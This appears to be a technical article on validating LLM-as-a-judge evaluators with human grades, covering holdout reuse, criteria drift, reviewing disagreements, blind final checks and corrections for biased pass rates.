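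Choi and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. In 5,000 simulated samples of 200 answers, weighting kept the bias in the model's estimated accuracy close to zero. The typical error was 4.6 points when the same number of answers was drawn from every group, and 2.5 points when the number was proportional to the group's size. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, which is better than drawing equally from every group. A team that insists on equal numbers of likely good and likely bad outputs may likewise get a larger error than it would from random sampling.

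EvalGen always picks the output with the highest or lowest score, so each output's chance of selection at each step is either one or zero, and a team can't use those chances to weight the grades. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of possible results in such a case, when every ungraded output could turn out either way. If an evaluator matches all 16 grades from a batch of 100 outputs, its agreement over the whole batch could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. EvalGen could avoid this by picking at random within a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group that together include every output. Because the scores change after each grade, it would have to record each output's chance of selection at every draw.

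When grades are scarce, a small random sample can easily be unrepresentative. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the outputs deliberately. Their method draws 20 random subsets and measures how the evaluator's scores correlate with those of other language models on each. It keeps the subset whose correlation is closest to the correlation over all outputs, and people grade only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method estimated the evaluator's correlation with human scores with 18.7% less error than random selection.

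Metric Match is designed to pick a typical subset, whereas EvalGen's rule picks extreme outputs. But Metric Match's estimates may be biased, and they are better only if other models are a good guide to which subsets are typical for people. A team that just wants a good guess may reasonably prefer Metric Match, but a guaranteed interval still requires knowing each output's chance of being sampled.

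### Graders who have already seen the holdout

Dwork and colleagues list "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" as one way people come to reuse a holdout adaptively. A person who grades the holdout and also writes criteria or prompts has read every output in it and decided every grade, so the software can't be their only source of information about it.

Suppose the shop's employee grades 100 holdout descriptions and remembers five odd ones that the current evaluator gets wrong, such as one that calls a wooden bowl dishwasher-safe. Adding a line to the prompt for each has the same effect as pasting in the five disagreements. Agreement on the holdout rises from 80% to 85%, but true agreement hardly changes.

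Adding noise to the scores doesn't fix this, because the noise averages zero and the noisy scores still average 85%. Differential privacy covers only what the software releases, not what the employee already knows. If the holdout had contained a different description instead of the wooden bowl's, the employee would have written a different prompt, however noisy the scores were. Thresholdout's corrections don't help either, because here the holdout score is the inflated one. The description-length argument fails too, because the software may have released only ten bits while the employee knows all 100 grades.

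Few people memorize a hundred grades. Most graders probably come away with general ideas about what they dislike, and those ideas also help on new descriptions. The resulting bias may often be small, but nobody can calculate it. If the shop could show that grading would have led the employee to one of at most 1,024 prompts, the half-width would be 23 points on 100 grades, the same as for ten yes-or-no answers. But there is no practical way to list the prompts a person might choose based on what they remember from grading.

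The grader's knowledge does no harm if the team finished its candidates before the grader saw any outputs. The candidates are then a fixed list, and the fixed-list correction covers the winner even if the grader wrote all of them. In the EvalGen study, seven of the nine practitioners settled on criteria before grading anything, which comes close to meeting this condition. But all nine had first looked over a table of the 100 outputs, and they typically added one or two criteria of their own to GPT-4's suggestions. Someone who reads an output usually has a fair idea of how they would grade it, so the added criteria may have depended on the data.

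Looking at outputs first is still useful. One practitioner who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who had not graded first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A team can follow that advice safely by excluding those 20 outputs from the scores.

In a team of at least two people, one person can grade both sets while another, the developer, writes the criteria and prompts. The developer can read the selection set with all its grades but learns about the holdout only from the software, as the guarantees require. The developer shouldn't see the holdout outputs even without their grades, because many of the grades would be easy to guess. The grader also has to avoid mentioning holdout outputs to the developer, even casually, and can use examples from the selection set to explain a standard.

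This division would suit some practitioners in the EvalGen study, who wanted colleagues such as product managers to do the grading. The evaluator's score would then measure agreement with those colleagues, whose standards may differ from the developer's. Someone working alone can instead finish the evaluator first and then grade outputs they have never seen.

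## What happens when grades and criteria are revised

The calculations so far have assumed that grades are fixed, but people who build evaluators often change their minds as they grade. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes in a grader's standards caused by the grading itself. They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

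### What the EvalGen users changed

The nine practitioners each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Five changed their standards as they graded. All five wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model wrote.

Two of the five required the names the model extracted from a tweet to be proper nouns. At first they gave a bad grade to any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. A sixth practitioner noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol while others dropped it, and began to reconsider what the hashtag rule should forbid, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

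Grading a few outputs before choosing criteria didn't prevent drift, since one of the two people who did so was among the five. Some participants changed earlier grades. One of the two practitioners who wanted to relax the proper-noun rule twice gave a bad grade only for consistency. Shankar and colleagues say such consistency may be good labeling practice but is bad for alignment, because the grade no longer reflects what the person thinks of the output.

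A user who changes standards halfway and keeps the old grades also has a problem, because some of those grades will count against an evaluator that correctly follows the new rule. Suppose the relaxed rule reverses the verdict on 20% of outputs, and the user adopts it after grading 8 of 16. An evaluator that follows it perfectly will match only about 14 of the 16 grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle the criteria. The practitioners adapted their criteria to the model's behavior, so new behavior could always prompt new criteria. The researchers compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing the meaning of a law.

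The study is too small and short to show that criteria never settle. Most participants also graded a task the researchers supplied, so they had little reason to hold firm views about it beforehand. Criteria may drift less for a shop employee who has edited product descriptions for ten years. But the study shows that drift can begin within minutes, even among people experienced with language models.

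### Later studies

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) found more stable criteria. Eight experts in fields such as medicine, education and law used a tool called Attune, which compares inputs in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the comparisons. Five experts added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. After that first check, they rarely changed the criteria and spent most of the remaining time adjusting how the criteria combined into a score.

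This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because Attune's criteria already came from the material the experts were scoring. One participant liked this and said that without such criteria "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". The scoring rules kept changing after the list of criteria had settled, and each person worked for only 35 to 40 minutes.

In a longer study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants didn't know it would return.

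The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the change could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A single person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was real. Two ratings per person are not enough to separate a change of standards from the ordinary inconsistency discussed in the last section.

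Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language model evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But ratings of the repeated idea had risen by more than that, and after the researchers subtracted each person's change on it, the difference was −0.16 points. They conclude that fitting the evaluator produced only temporary gains.

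The evidence for that is weak, because the interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and the original 0.29. The safer conclusion is that a team can't tell a better evaluator from a more generous grader unless some items stay the same between rounds.

The researchers found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. But participants rated the same eight qualities in both rounds and couldn't add others, so the study couldn't detect new criteria like those EvalGen's users wanted.

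### Correcting slips without seeing the evaluator's verdict

A grader may change a grade just to correct a slip, such as a misread sentence or a click on the wrong button. They may also change it after looking again at outputs where the evaluator disagreed with them, or because they have decided that the criterion itself was wrong. These three kinds of change affect the evaluator's score in different ways.

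Suppose the shop's evaluator is right on 80 of 100 descriptions, where "right" means that it gives the verdict the employee would give after careful thought. The employee grades quickly and slips on 10% of descriptions, independently of the evaluator's errors. On average, the 100 descriptions divide like this:

| | Employee right | Employee slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right | 72 | 8 |
| Evaluator wrong | 18 | 2 |

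The two agree on 74 descriptions. These include the 2 on which both are wrong, because with only two possible verdicts, two errors match.

If the employee rechecks all 100 descriptions without seeing the evaluator's verdicts and corrects every slip, agreement rises to 80%, the evaluator's true rate. Rechecking a random half raises it to about 77%.

The statistical guarantees still hold after this kind of correction. Each new grade depends only on the description and on a standard the employee already had, so the graded descriptions are still independent draws. The population has changed from quick grades to careful ones, which the shop probably wanted from the start.

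### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking every grade is tedious, and many tools list the disagreements, so people tend to recheck only those. In the example, the employee rechecks the 26 disagreements, corrects the 8 slips, and confirms that the evaluator was wrong about the other 18. Agreement rises from 74% to 82%, which is higher than the true 80%.

The extra 2 points come from the descriptions on which both were wrong. They looked like agreements, so the employee never reviewed them. If the evaluator's true rate is a and the employee's slip rate is s, then:

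Agreement after a perfect review of disagreements = a + (1 − a) × s

The overstatement, (1 − a) × s, is small when the evaluator is good and the employee is careful. It grows if both tend to misgrade the same descriptions. If 5 of the employee's 10 slips were on the 20 descriptions the evaluator got wrong, agreement would be 80% before the review and 85% after it.

A larger error arises if the evaluator's verdict influences the employee. Some of the 18 real errors will be close calls, and the evaluator may come with a plausible explanation. Suppose the employee gives way on a third of them. Another 6 disagreements become agreements, and the score reaches 88%. If y is the share of real errors on which the employee gives way:

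Agreement = a + (1 − a) × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) × y

In this example, the score rises by 1.8 points for each additional 10% of the time that the employee gives way. An employee who always gave way would produce a score of 100%. Collecting more grades wouldn't help, because 10,000 of them would only give the shop a more precise estimate of 88%.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have made the same mistake with diagnostic tests. In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, they compare a new test with an older one known to be imperfect. Where the two disagree, they run a third test to decide which was right, then recalculate the new test's performance. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) discusses the method's wide use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia.

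The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using the revised results. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. The new test and the old test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A highly accurate third test then matches the new test on 8 of the 9 disagreements, which raises agreement to 219 patients, or 99.5%.

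In this example, the guidance also gives the third test's results for the other 211 patients. Both tests were wrong about 7 of them. That means the new test was right for 212 of the 220 patients, or 96.4%, so the original figure was much closer to the truth than the revised one.

Reviewing only disagreements can never lower the score, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. According to the guidance, even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the score. In the shop's example, coin flips would turn about 13 of the 26 disagreements into agreements, for a score of 87%.

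However, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that either the original or the revised figure can be closer to the truth, depending on how the errors are distributed. The shop's revised 82% is closer to the true 80% than the original 74%, but the shop can't know this without checking some of the agreements.

The FDA and Hawkins and colleagues recommend doing that. In an example Hawkins and colleagues invented, 3,000 specimens have results from a new test and an imperfect older test. The researchers use a perfect test to recheck 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of positive and negative results, then weight the results by the size of each group. The new test's estimated sensitivity (the medical equivalent of coverage) rises from 90% to 95.6%. This takes 800 rechecks, while simply comparing the new test with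 the perfect one would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

Sampling saves less work when there are only 100 grades. If the shop rechecked all 26 disagreements and a random 26 of the 74 agreements, it would miss both shared errors 42% of the time. It would do better to recheck all 100 grades, with the evaluator's verdicts hidden.

The practice continues in medicine. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the panel's positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after resolution testing of 62 discrepant results, though 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved.

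Attune's users built their validation sets in a similar way. Seven of the eight compared their opinions with the system's scores and recorded their own score when they disagreed. Each person annotated only three to eight inputs, and some used them to track progress over later revisions. A set made up entirely of disagreements starts at 0% agreement, so it can show improvement but not whether a revision has made previously correct scores wrong.

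### How reviewed grades distort the choice between evaluators

Reviewing one evaluator's disagreements also affects any comparison with another. Suppose evaluator B is exactly as good as evaluator A, and its errors are independent of A's and of the employee's. The employee reviews only A's disagreements, and the shop then scores both evaluators on the revised grades:

| What the employee does | A's agreement | B's agreement |
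|---|---|---|
| Leaves the first grades alone | 74% | 74% |
| Rechecks everything without seeing any verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Corrects slips among A's disagreements | 82% | 79% |
| Also gives way on a third of A's real errors | 88% | 75% |
| Flips a coin for each of A's disagreements | 87% | 71% |

When the employee defers to A, some correct grades are changed to match A's errors. B then loses points on those items if it grades them correctly. A shop that reviews its current evaluator's disagreements every month could therefore reject a better replacement. The FDA guidance warns of a similar effect when a new test's result helps determine the standard researchers use to judge that test.

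These figures depend heavily on how often graders give way, and the one-third used here is only an assumption. Zhang and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot's 2025 article on feedback loops between people and AI as evidence that exposure to AI material changes people's judgments. Graders therefore probably give way sometimes, but this evidence doesn't show how often someone regrading product descriptions would.

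The shop could estimate its own rate by taking descriptions that the employee has graded the same way twice, showing them again with the opposite verdict attached, and counting how many grades change. The employee would have to know beforehand that some of the verdicts might be false, which could make them more cautious than usual.

### Changing the criterion: a list of rubrics

When a grader relaxes a rule from "all" to "most", the earlier grades were still correct under the old rule. A rubric is a complete set of grading rules, and changing it changes the population, because the same descriptions now have different grades.

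We can, in principle, keep the statistical guarantee. Our argument extends the union bound and doesn't come from the works cited here.

Suppose that before anyone reads the sampled descriptions, the shop writes down M rubrics it might use. Each description has a verdict under each rubric, even if the employee never works it out. The shop also has a fixed list of k candidate evaluators. For each rubric and candidate, agreement is then an average over n independent descriptions.

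There are M × k such pairs, all settled before the grading. The union bound therefore covers all of them:

t = √(ln(2Mk/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured agreement under every rubric is within t of its true value. The employee can read all the descriptions, change rubrics several times and pick the rubric that makes the evaluator look best. The interval still holds for the final evaluator and rubric, as long as the employee applies that rubric to every description in the sample.

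These are the half-widths for 20 candidates at 95% confidence:

| Rubrics on the list | Possible pairs | 16 grades | 100 grades | 300 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 46 points | 18 points | 11 points |
| 2 | 40 | 48 points | 19 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 200 | 53 points | 21 points | 12 points |
| 1,024 | 20,480 | 65 points | 26 points | 15 points |

The proper-noun rule had two versions, so allowing for both would add about 1 point with 100 grades. The last row covers ten optional rules that the shop can include or leave out in any combination, and allowing for all the combinations adds only 8 points.

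The argument also holds if a developer rewrites the evaluators after learning which rubric the employee settled on, but nothing else about the graded descriptions. If the developer writes 20 new candidates to suit that rubric, each of the M rubrics leads to its own 20 candidates, so there are still only M × 20 pairs.

### Where the list fails

The main weakness is that people rarely know their possible rubrics in advance. Five of EvalGen's nine users wanted new criteria because they saw unexpected types of bad output. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule from "all" to "most" thought of doing so only after seeing the outputs, though someone could have listed both versions beforehand. Different outputs might have suggested different changes, and a valid count has to include those changes too.

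A rubric written in response to the sample can hide almost any amount of disagreement. Suppose the evaluator disagrees with the employee on 20 of 100 descriptions, and the employee adds an exception to the rubric for each one. Agreement reaches 100% because the employee has overfitted the rubric, rather than the evaluator, to the sample, and the exceptions may hardly ever apply to new descriptions.

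The shop could try to avoid this by counting every rubric it could write. If a rubric is 20 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰ possible rubrics. The union bound can cover them all, but the shop would then need about 9,500 grades to get a half-width of 10 points.

Researchers who revise criteria after seeing scores face this problem even when they do it carefully. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested how well language models decide which papers belong in a literature review. For seven reviews with a lot of disagreement, one researcher rewrote the inclusion criteria and another checked the changes. They then ran eight models again on the 448 sampled papers from those reviews. Because the earlier results had determined which criteria to rewrite, scores on the same papers don't have the protection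 of a fixed list, although clearer criteria may well help the models.

The argument can also fail when grades depend on grading order, because a description then has no definite verdict of its own. Suppose 30 of the shop's 100 descriptions contain a hashtag, and the employee's reaction to the first one determines how they grade the other 29. The evaluator passes all 30 and matches 56 of the remaining 70 grades. Its agreement will be 86% if the employee accepts the first hashtag and 56% if not. With 1,000 descriptions, the same decision would determine about 300 grades, so a larger sample wouldn't narrow the gap.

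The shop can fix this case by putting both hashtag rules on the list. Vaguer effects of order, such as being harsh on the first few essays, are harder to list. They may not always be large, since Zhang and colleagues found that neither an idea's position nor the quality of the ideas before it significantly predicted its rating. But their participants rated only seven ideas per round, far fewer than a grader would get through in an afternoon.

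If the employee's verdict depends on the evaluator's, the formula can be valid but misleading. Suppose the employee gives way to the evaluator predictably, so that each combination of rubric, candidate and description always produces the same grade. The union bound then applies, but to how often the evaluator matches an employee who has already seen its verdict. In the earlier example, that agreement would be 88%, while the evaluator would match only 80% of the employee's own careful judgments.

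### Why the revised grades may still be better

Revising grades can still be right, because the first grades may measure the wrong thing. Suppose relaxing a rule reverses the correct verdict on 15 of 100 descriptions. Evaluator A matches 90% of verdicts under the old rule, and evaluator B matches 90% under the new one. If their errors are unrelated to which verdicts changed, each matches only about 78% under the other rule. A shop that refuses to revise its grades will choose A and report a score that is accurate for the old rule, which its employee no longer uses.

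In *AlignEval*, Yan argues that people should adjust their criteria to the model's outputs as well as adjusting the evaluator to people. Teams that write criteria without looking at data tend to check for defects that rarely occur, or demand things the technology can't yet do. Yan recommends labeling 50 to 100 outputs before writing any criteria.

This is good advice for finding out what to measure, but later standards aren't always better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated language model answers over three rounds. Their standards drifted, and they merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Revised grades from such a process could be less useful than the first ones.

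The reason for a revision therefore matters. The two practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized that one ordinary noun does little harm. But in EvalGen's medical task, the outputs weren't supposed to reveal a patient's identity. A grader who began to tolerate the occasional leaked name because the model leaked names so often would be lowering the standard to match the model's performance.

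The employee may have concluded from the shop's 100 descriptions that the old rule was too strict. Even if revising it was sensible, agreement on those same descriptions is no longer a reliable estimate of how well the evaluator follows the new rule, unless that rule was already on a list.

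## Ways to divide grades so that the final check is valid

The shop's human grades influenced its choice of evaluator and criteria, so it still needs a score that those choices can't bias. Suppose it can collect 120 grades. It could split them once, rotate them through nested cross-validation, reuse them all and correct for having chosen from a fixed list of candidates, or save some of the 120 for grading new descriptions at the end.

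| Procedure | What the score estimates | Grades behind the score | What it asks of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random split | Agreement of the evaluator kept, under the criteria in force at grading | 60 | Keep the held-out half away from whoever writes the evaluator |
| Nested cross-validation | Average agreement of evaluators chosen this way | 120, but with no simple guaranteed interval | Apply one standard throughout and take no part in the selection |
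| Reuse with a fixed-list correction | Agreement of the evaluator kept, if the list came before the grades | 120 | Never revise a candidate or a criterion |
| Fresh sample after freezing | Agreement of the evaluator kept, under the final criteria | 60 | Grade a second time, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts |

### Splitting the grades once

The shop should split its grades at random before anyone uses them, keeping similar outputs in the same half. If descriptions of the same kettle in different colors end up in both halves, an evaluator fitted to one half will do well on the other without being any better on new products. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, because many of the altered notes in their benchmark of AI-written medical notes came from the same consultations. They therefore split the benchmark by consultation.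 Before the prompt search began, they set aside 47 consultations, which supplied 151 test pairs, and they ran their prompt optimizer on the other 65.

Splitting the grades makes the choice of evaluator less reliable, since fewer grades go into it. Suppose the two leading candidates truly agree with the employee on 85% and 80% of descriptions, and give different verdicts on 15%. The better one scores higher about 92% of the time with 120 grades and about 84% with 60. A wrong choice lowers true agreement by 5 points, so halving the selection set lowers it by 0.4 points on average, which is a small loss for an unbiased score.

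After the check, the shop may want to choose again using all 120 grades. If it then picks a different evaluator, the validation score is for an evaluator it no longer uses.

### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation rotates the data so that every grade helps with both selection and testing. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias from using the same cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings and to estimate its error. They generated datasets of 40 samples, with 6,000 random measurements per sample. The two classes didn't differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The estimated error of the winning settings averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another.

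Nested cross-validation puts the whole selection inside a second loop. Varma and Simon removed each of the 40 samples in turn, chose the settings by cross-validation on the other 39, and tested the resulting classifier on the removed sample. For the first type of classifier, the average error estimate was now 54.2%.

They attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but on pure noise the number of samples can't change the true error. A more likely cause is that removing a sample leaves its class outnumbered 20 to 19, which biases the classifier toward the wrong class. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that, in simulations on random data, nested cross-validation and a single split both stayed at chance level, whatever the sample size.

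The shop could divide its 120 grades into ten groups of 12. For each group, it would choose an evaluator using the other 108 grades and score that evaluator on the 12. The average of the ten scores estimates how well this way of choosing works with 108 grades, but it isn't a separate test of the evaluator chosen using all 120.

If one evaluator is far enough ahead to win all ten rounds, the average of its ten scores is its agreement on all 120 grades, which is what the shop would have reported by reusing them. If luck put that evaluator ahead, the nested score is just as inflated. Nested cross-validation is unbiased only on average, because this inflation is offset in close contests, where the evaluator that wins on 108 grades tends to do worse than its competitors on the remaining 12.

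Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a version of this for ordinary linear regression. Under standard assumptions and for a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model actually fitted. Cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs would therefore be equally informative about that model. Choosing an evaluator from a list isn't linear regression, so the result may not fully apply.

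Confidence intervals from cross-validation can also be too narrow, because each data point is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

The shop would also have to rerun its selection ten times from scratch. Software can do that if the selection uses a fixed list or a prompt optimizer, but a person who has read the disagreements can't forget them before the next round. Nested cross-validation is therefore more useful for comparing two prompt optimizers than for reporting on one evaluator.

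### Reused and fresh grades compared

The fixed-list correction and a fresh check both give intervals for the one evaluator the shop keeps. The table shows the results for a budget of 120 grades at 95% confidence. The last two columns give the lower limit on true agreement if the evaluator matches 90% of the grades used to score it.

| Use of the 120 grades | Half-width, Hoeffding | Lower limit, Hoeffding | Lower limit, exact binomial |
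|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse all 120, best of 625 sets | 20.5 points | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Reuse all 120, best of 20 | 16.7 points | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Select on 80, check on 40 fresh | 21.5 points | 68.5% | 76.3% |
| Select on 60, check on 60 fresh | 17.5 points | 72.5% | 79.5% |

With 625 possible sets, reusing all 120 grades and checking on 40 fresh ones both give a margin of error of about 21 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, 44 fresh grades are enough to match reuse. That is about 36% of the budget, and the percentage is the same for any budget. With only 20 candidates, matching reuse takes about 66 fresh grades. Exact intervals favor fresh grades slightly more, so that checking on 40 beats reuse with 625 sets and checking on 60 is about as good as reuse with 20 candidates.

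The table compares equal scores, but a reused score is usually higher because of the winner's curse. Suppose luck raises the score of the best of 625 sets from 85% to 90%. Its exact lower limit is then 75%, compared with 73% for a score of 85% on 60 fresh grades. So if the list was fixed and the shop only needs a guaranteed minimum, reuse can do as well as a fresh check. The fresh score is a better estimate of the agreement itself because it is right on average.

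### Freezing the evaluator and grading blind

Few teams have a fixed list of candidate evaluators. If the shop revised its evaluator ten times after seeing exact scores on all 120 grades, a bound that covers every possible sequence of scores has a half-width of 46 points. If the developer also read the cases where the evaluator disagreed with the human grades, no useful bound remains.

The half-width on 60 fresh grades is 17.5 points regardless of how many times the evaluator was revised. The new descriptions are drawn only after the final version is chosen, so the bound has to cover just that one evaluator.

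Fresh grades also solve the problem of changed criteria, because the new descriptions can't have suggested the rules that the employee applies to them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The shop writes down the criteria, the evaluator's exact prompt, its model version and settings, the number of grades, and the score that will count as a pass.
2. It draws new descriptions at random from those its model currently writes.
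3. The employee grades all of them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
4. Software runs the evaluator and reports the agreement.

If the employee wants to change a rule during the third step, the safe course is to finish under the written criteria and save the change for the next version. The employee can also recheck all the grades for slips, but only before anyone sees the verdicts.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show why it matters to hide an LLM's verdicts from human graders. They had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination, and counted a label if at least three of five people chose it. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with the labels of people who had worked without suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

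GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from changes in the human labels. Having five people review each excerpt didn't prevent this, and the suggestions didn't save time. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task and note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence. An employee with firm views on product descriptions might be harder to influence, but hiding the verdicts has no downside.

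Even a strict final check can have too little data to be conclusive. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), coding agents searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. Shin assembled the holdout only after all three searches, totaling 661 experiments, had ended, and scored the winning methods on it once. On the data used in the search, the three winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. On the holdout, the first two had errors about 5% and 19% lower than the simple average, but the third had errors 9% higher. Even the two improvements could be due to luck, since there were only 36 quarters of data.

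Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that even a modest check can help with evaluators, since checking on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain.

### When the final check fails

A good evaluator can fail the final check by chance. Suppose the shop requires an exact lower limit on agreement of at least 70%. With 60 fresh grades, the evaluator has to match at least 50. An evaluator whose true agreement is 85% will do that only about 72% of the time. The shop should calculate this risk before it sets the pass mark, because afterward it will be tempted to explain a failure away.

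If the evaluator fails the final check, somebody should read the cases where it disagreed with the human grades, since they may show what is wrong. The 60 grades are then no longer fresh, so the shop can add them to its selection set but needs new grades to check the revised evaluator.

The shop can also plan for up to three checks from the start and divide the 5% risk of error equally among them. The half-width of the confidence interval on 60 grades then rises from 17.5 to 20 points, and the pass mark rises from 50 matches to 51. Without this adjustment, three separate 95% checks have about a 14% chance of producing at least one misleading interval. If each check uses a new batch, the developer can read every disagreement after a failure, but the shop may need 180 grades.

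*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan that needs fewer human grades, built into a system that tests each new version of a machine learning model. The developer learns only that a version failed, and testing on that batch stops once a version passes. The planned checks therefore amount to a fixed list, as in the SparseValidate example. The shop could make all three checks on one batch of 60 with the same 20-point half-width, provided the developer doesn't see the disagreements until the batch is used up. The developer can then use the batch as development data.

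Continuing to test on the same batch after a pass requires more labels. For 32 checks with a tolerance of 5 points and a one in 10,000 risk of error, Renggli and colleagues calculate that 6,279 labels are needed, compared with 2,536 if testing stops at the first pass. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many of their users, assuming two seconds per label, but few people could judge a product description that fast.

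*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) also allows testing to continue after a change passes. It represents the possible sequences of approvals and rejections as a tree, and limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable change anywhere in the tree.

### Choosing which outputs to grade

When grades are expensive, a team may pick the outputs for its final check carefully instead of at random. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, picks a subset that is typical for other language models. On average, it needed 32.5% fewer grades than random selection to reach the same error. In an example with medical experts paid $500 an hour, it needed 25 grades instead of 50, which saved about $1,042.

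The method did worse than random selection on some datasets. Unell and colleagues trace this to a failure of its main assumption, that such a subset is also typical for people. The method also takes the evaluator as given, so it doesn't correct for how the team chose the evaluator.

Metric Match helps most when grades are very scarce. With five grades, it came closer to the truth than random selection in 57 to 64% of trials, depending on the measure of correlation. With 50 grades, that fell to 47 to 53%. For a check on 60 grades, the shop would gain little from Metric Match and would lose its guaranteed interval.

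### How an inflated score distorts later results

Teams often use an evaluator's measured accuracy in further calculations. Suppose the shop runs its evaluator on thousands of descriptions to estimate what share of them is good. The evaluator's raw pass rate is biased, because it passes some bad descriptions and fails some good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With C for coverage and F for the false failure rate, it is:

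Corrected pass rate = (raw pass rate + C − 1) ÷ (C − F)

(Lee and colleagues write it in terms of sensitivity and specificity. If "positive" means a good output, sensitivity is 1 − F and specificity is C.)

Suppose half of the new descriptions are good. The evaluator truly has a coverage of 0.70 and a false failure rate of 0.10, so it passes 90% of the good half and 30% of the bad half, for a raw pass rate of 60%. But the shop measured both rates on the grades it had used to choose the evaluator, and they came out too favorable:

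| | True error rates | Rates from reused grades |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected pass rate | 50% | 56% |
| 95% margin of error | 11.5 points | 6.3 points |

The correction removes the whole 10-point error when it uses the true rates, but less than 4 points when it uses the inflated ones, because they make the evaluator look more accurate and so less in need of correction. The inflated rates also shrink the margin of error by almost half, so the biased estimate looks more precise than the correct one. These margins assume 60 good and 60 bad graded descriptions and leave out Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments. Running the evaluator on more descriptions wouldn't reduce the remaining error, which comes from C and F.

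*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the problem gets worse as C − F gets smaller. If half the outputs are good, each point of error in coverage moves the corrected rate by about 0.8 points when C − F is 0.6 and about 2.5 points when it is 0.2.

An evaluator's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as C and F stay the same. Fiedler compared two models' answers to exam questions using error rates measured on only one of the models. In one case, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. A shop that switches to a new writing model should therefore measure C and F again.

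Sometimes the shop would get a more precise estimate by skipping the correction. If it grades 60 random descriptions, it can estimate the overall share of good ones from those grades alone, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Using the same 60 grades to correct this evaluator's pass rate gives a margin of about 16. By Lee and colleagues' formula, an evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right on more than about 85% of each before the correction can improve on the human grades alone. None of the seven evaluators they assessed this way with Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.
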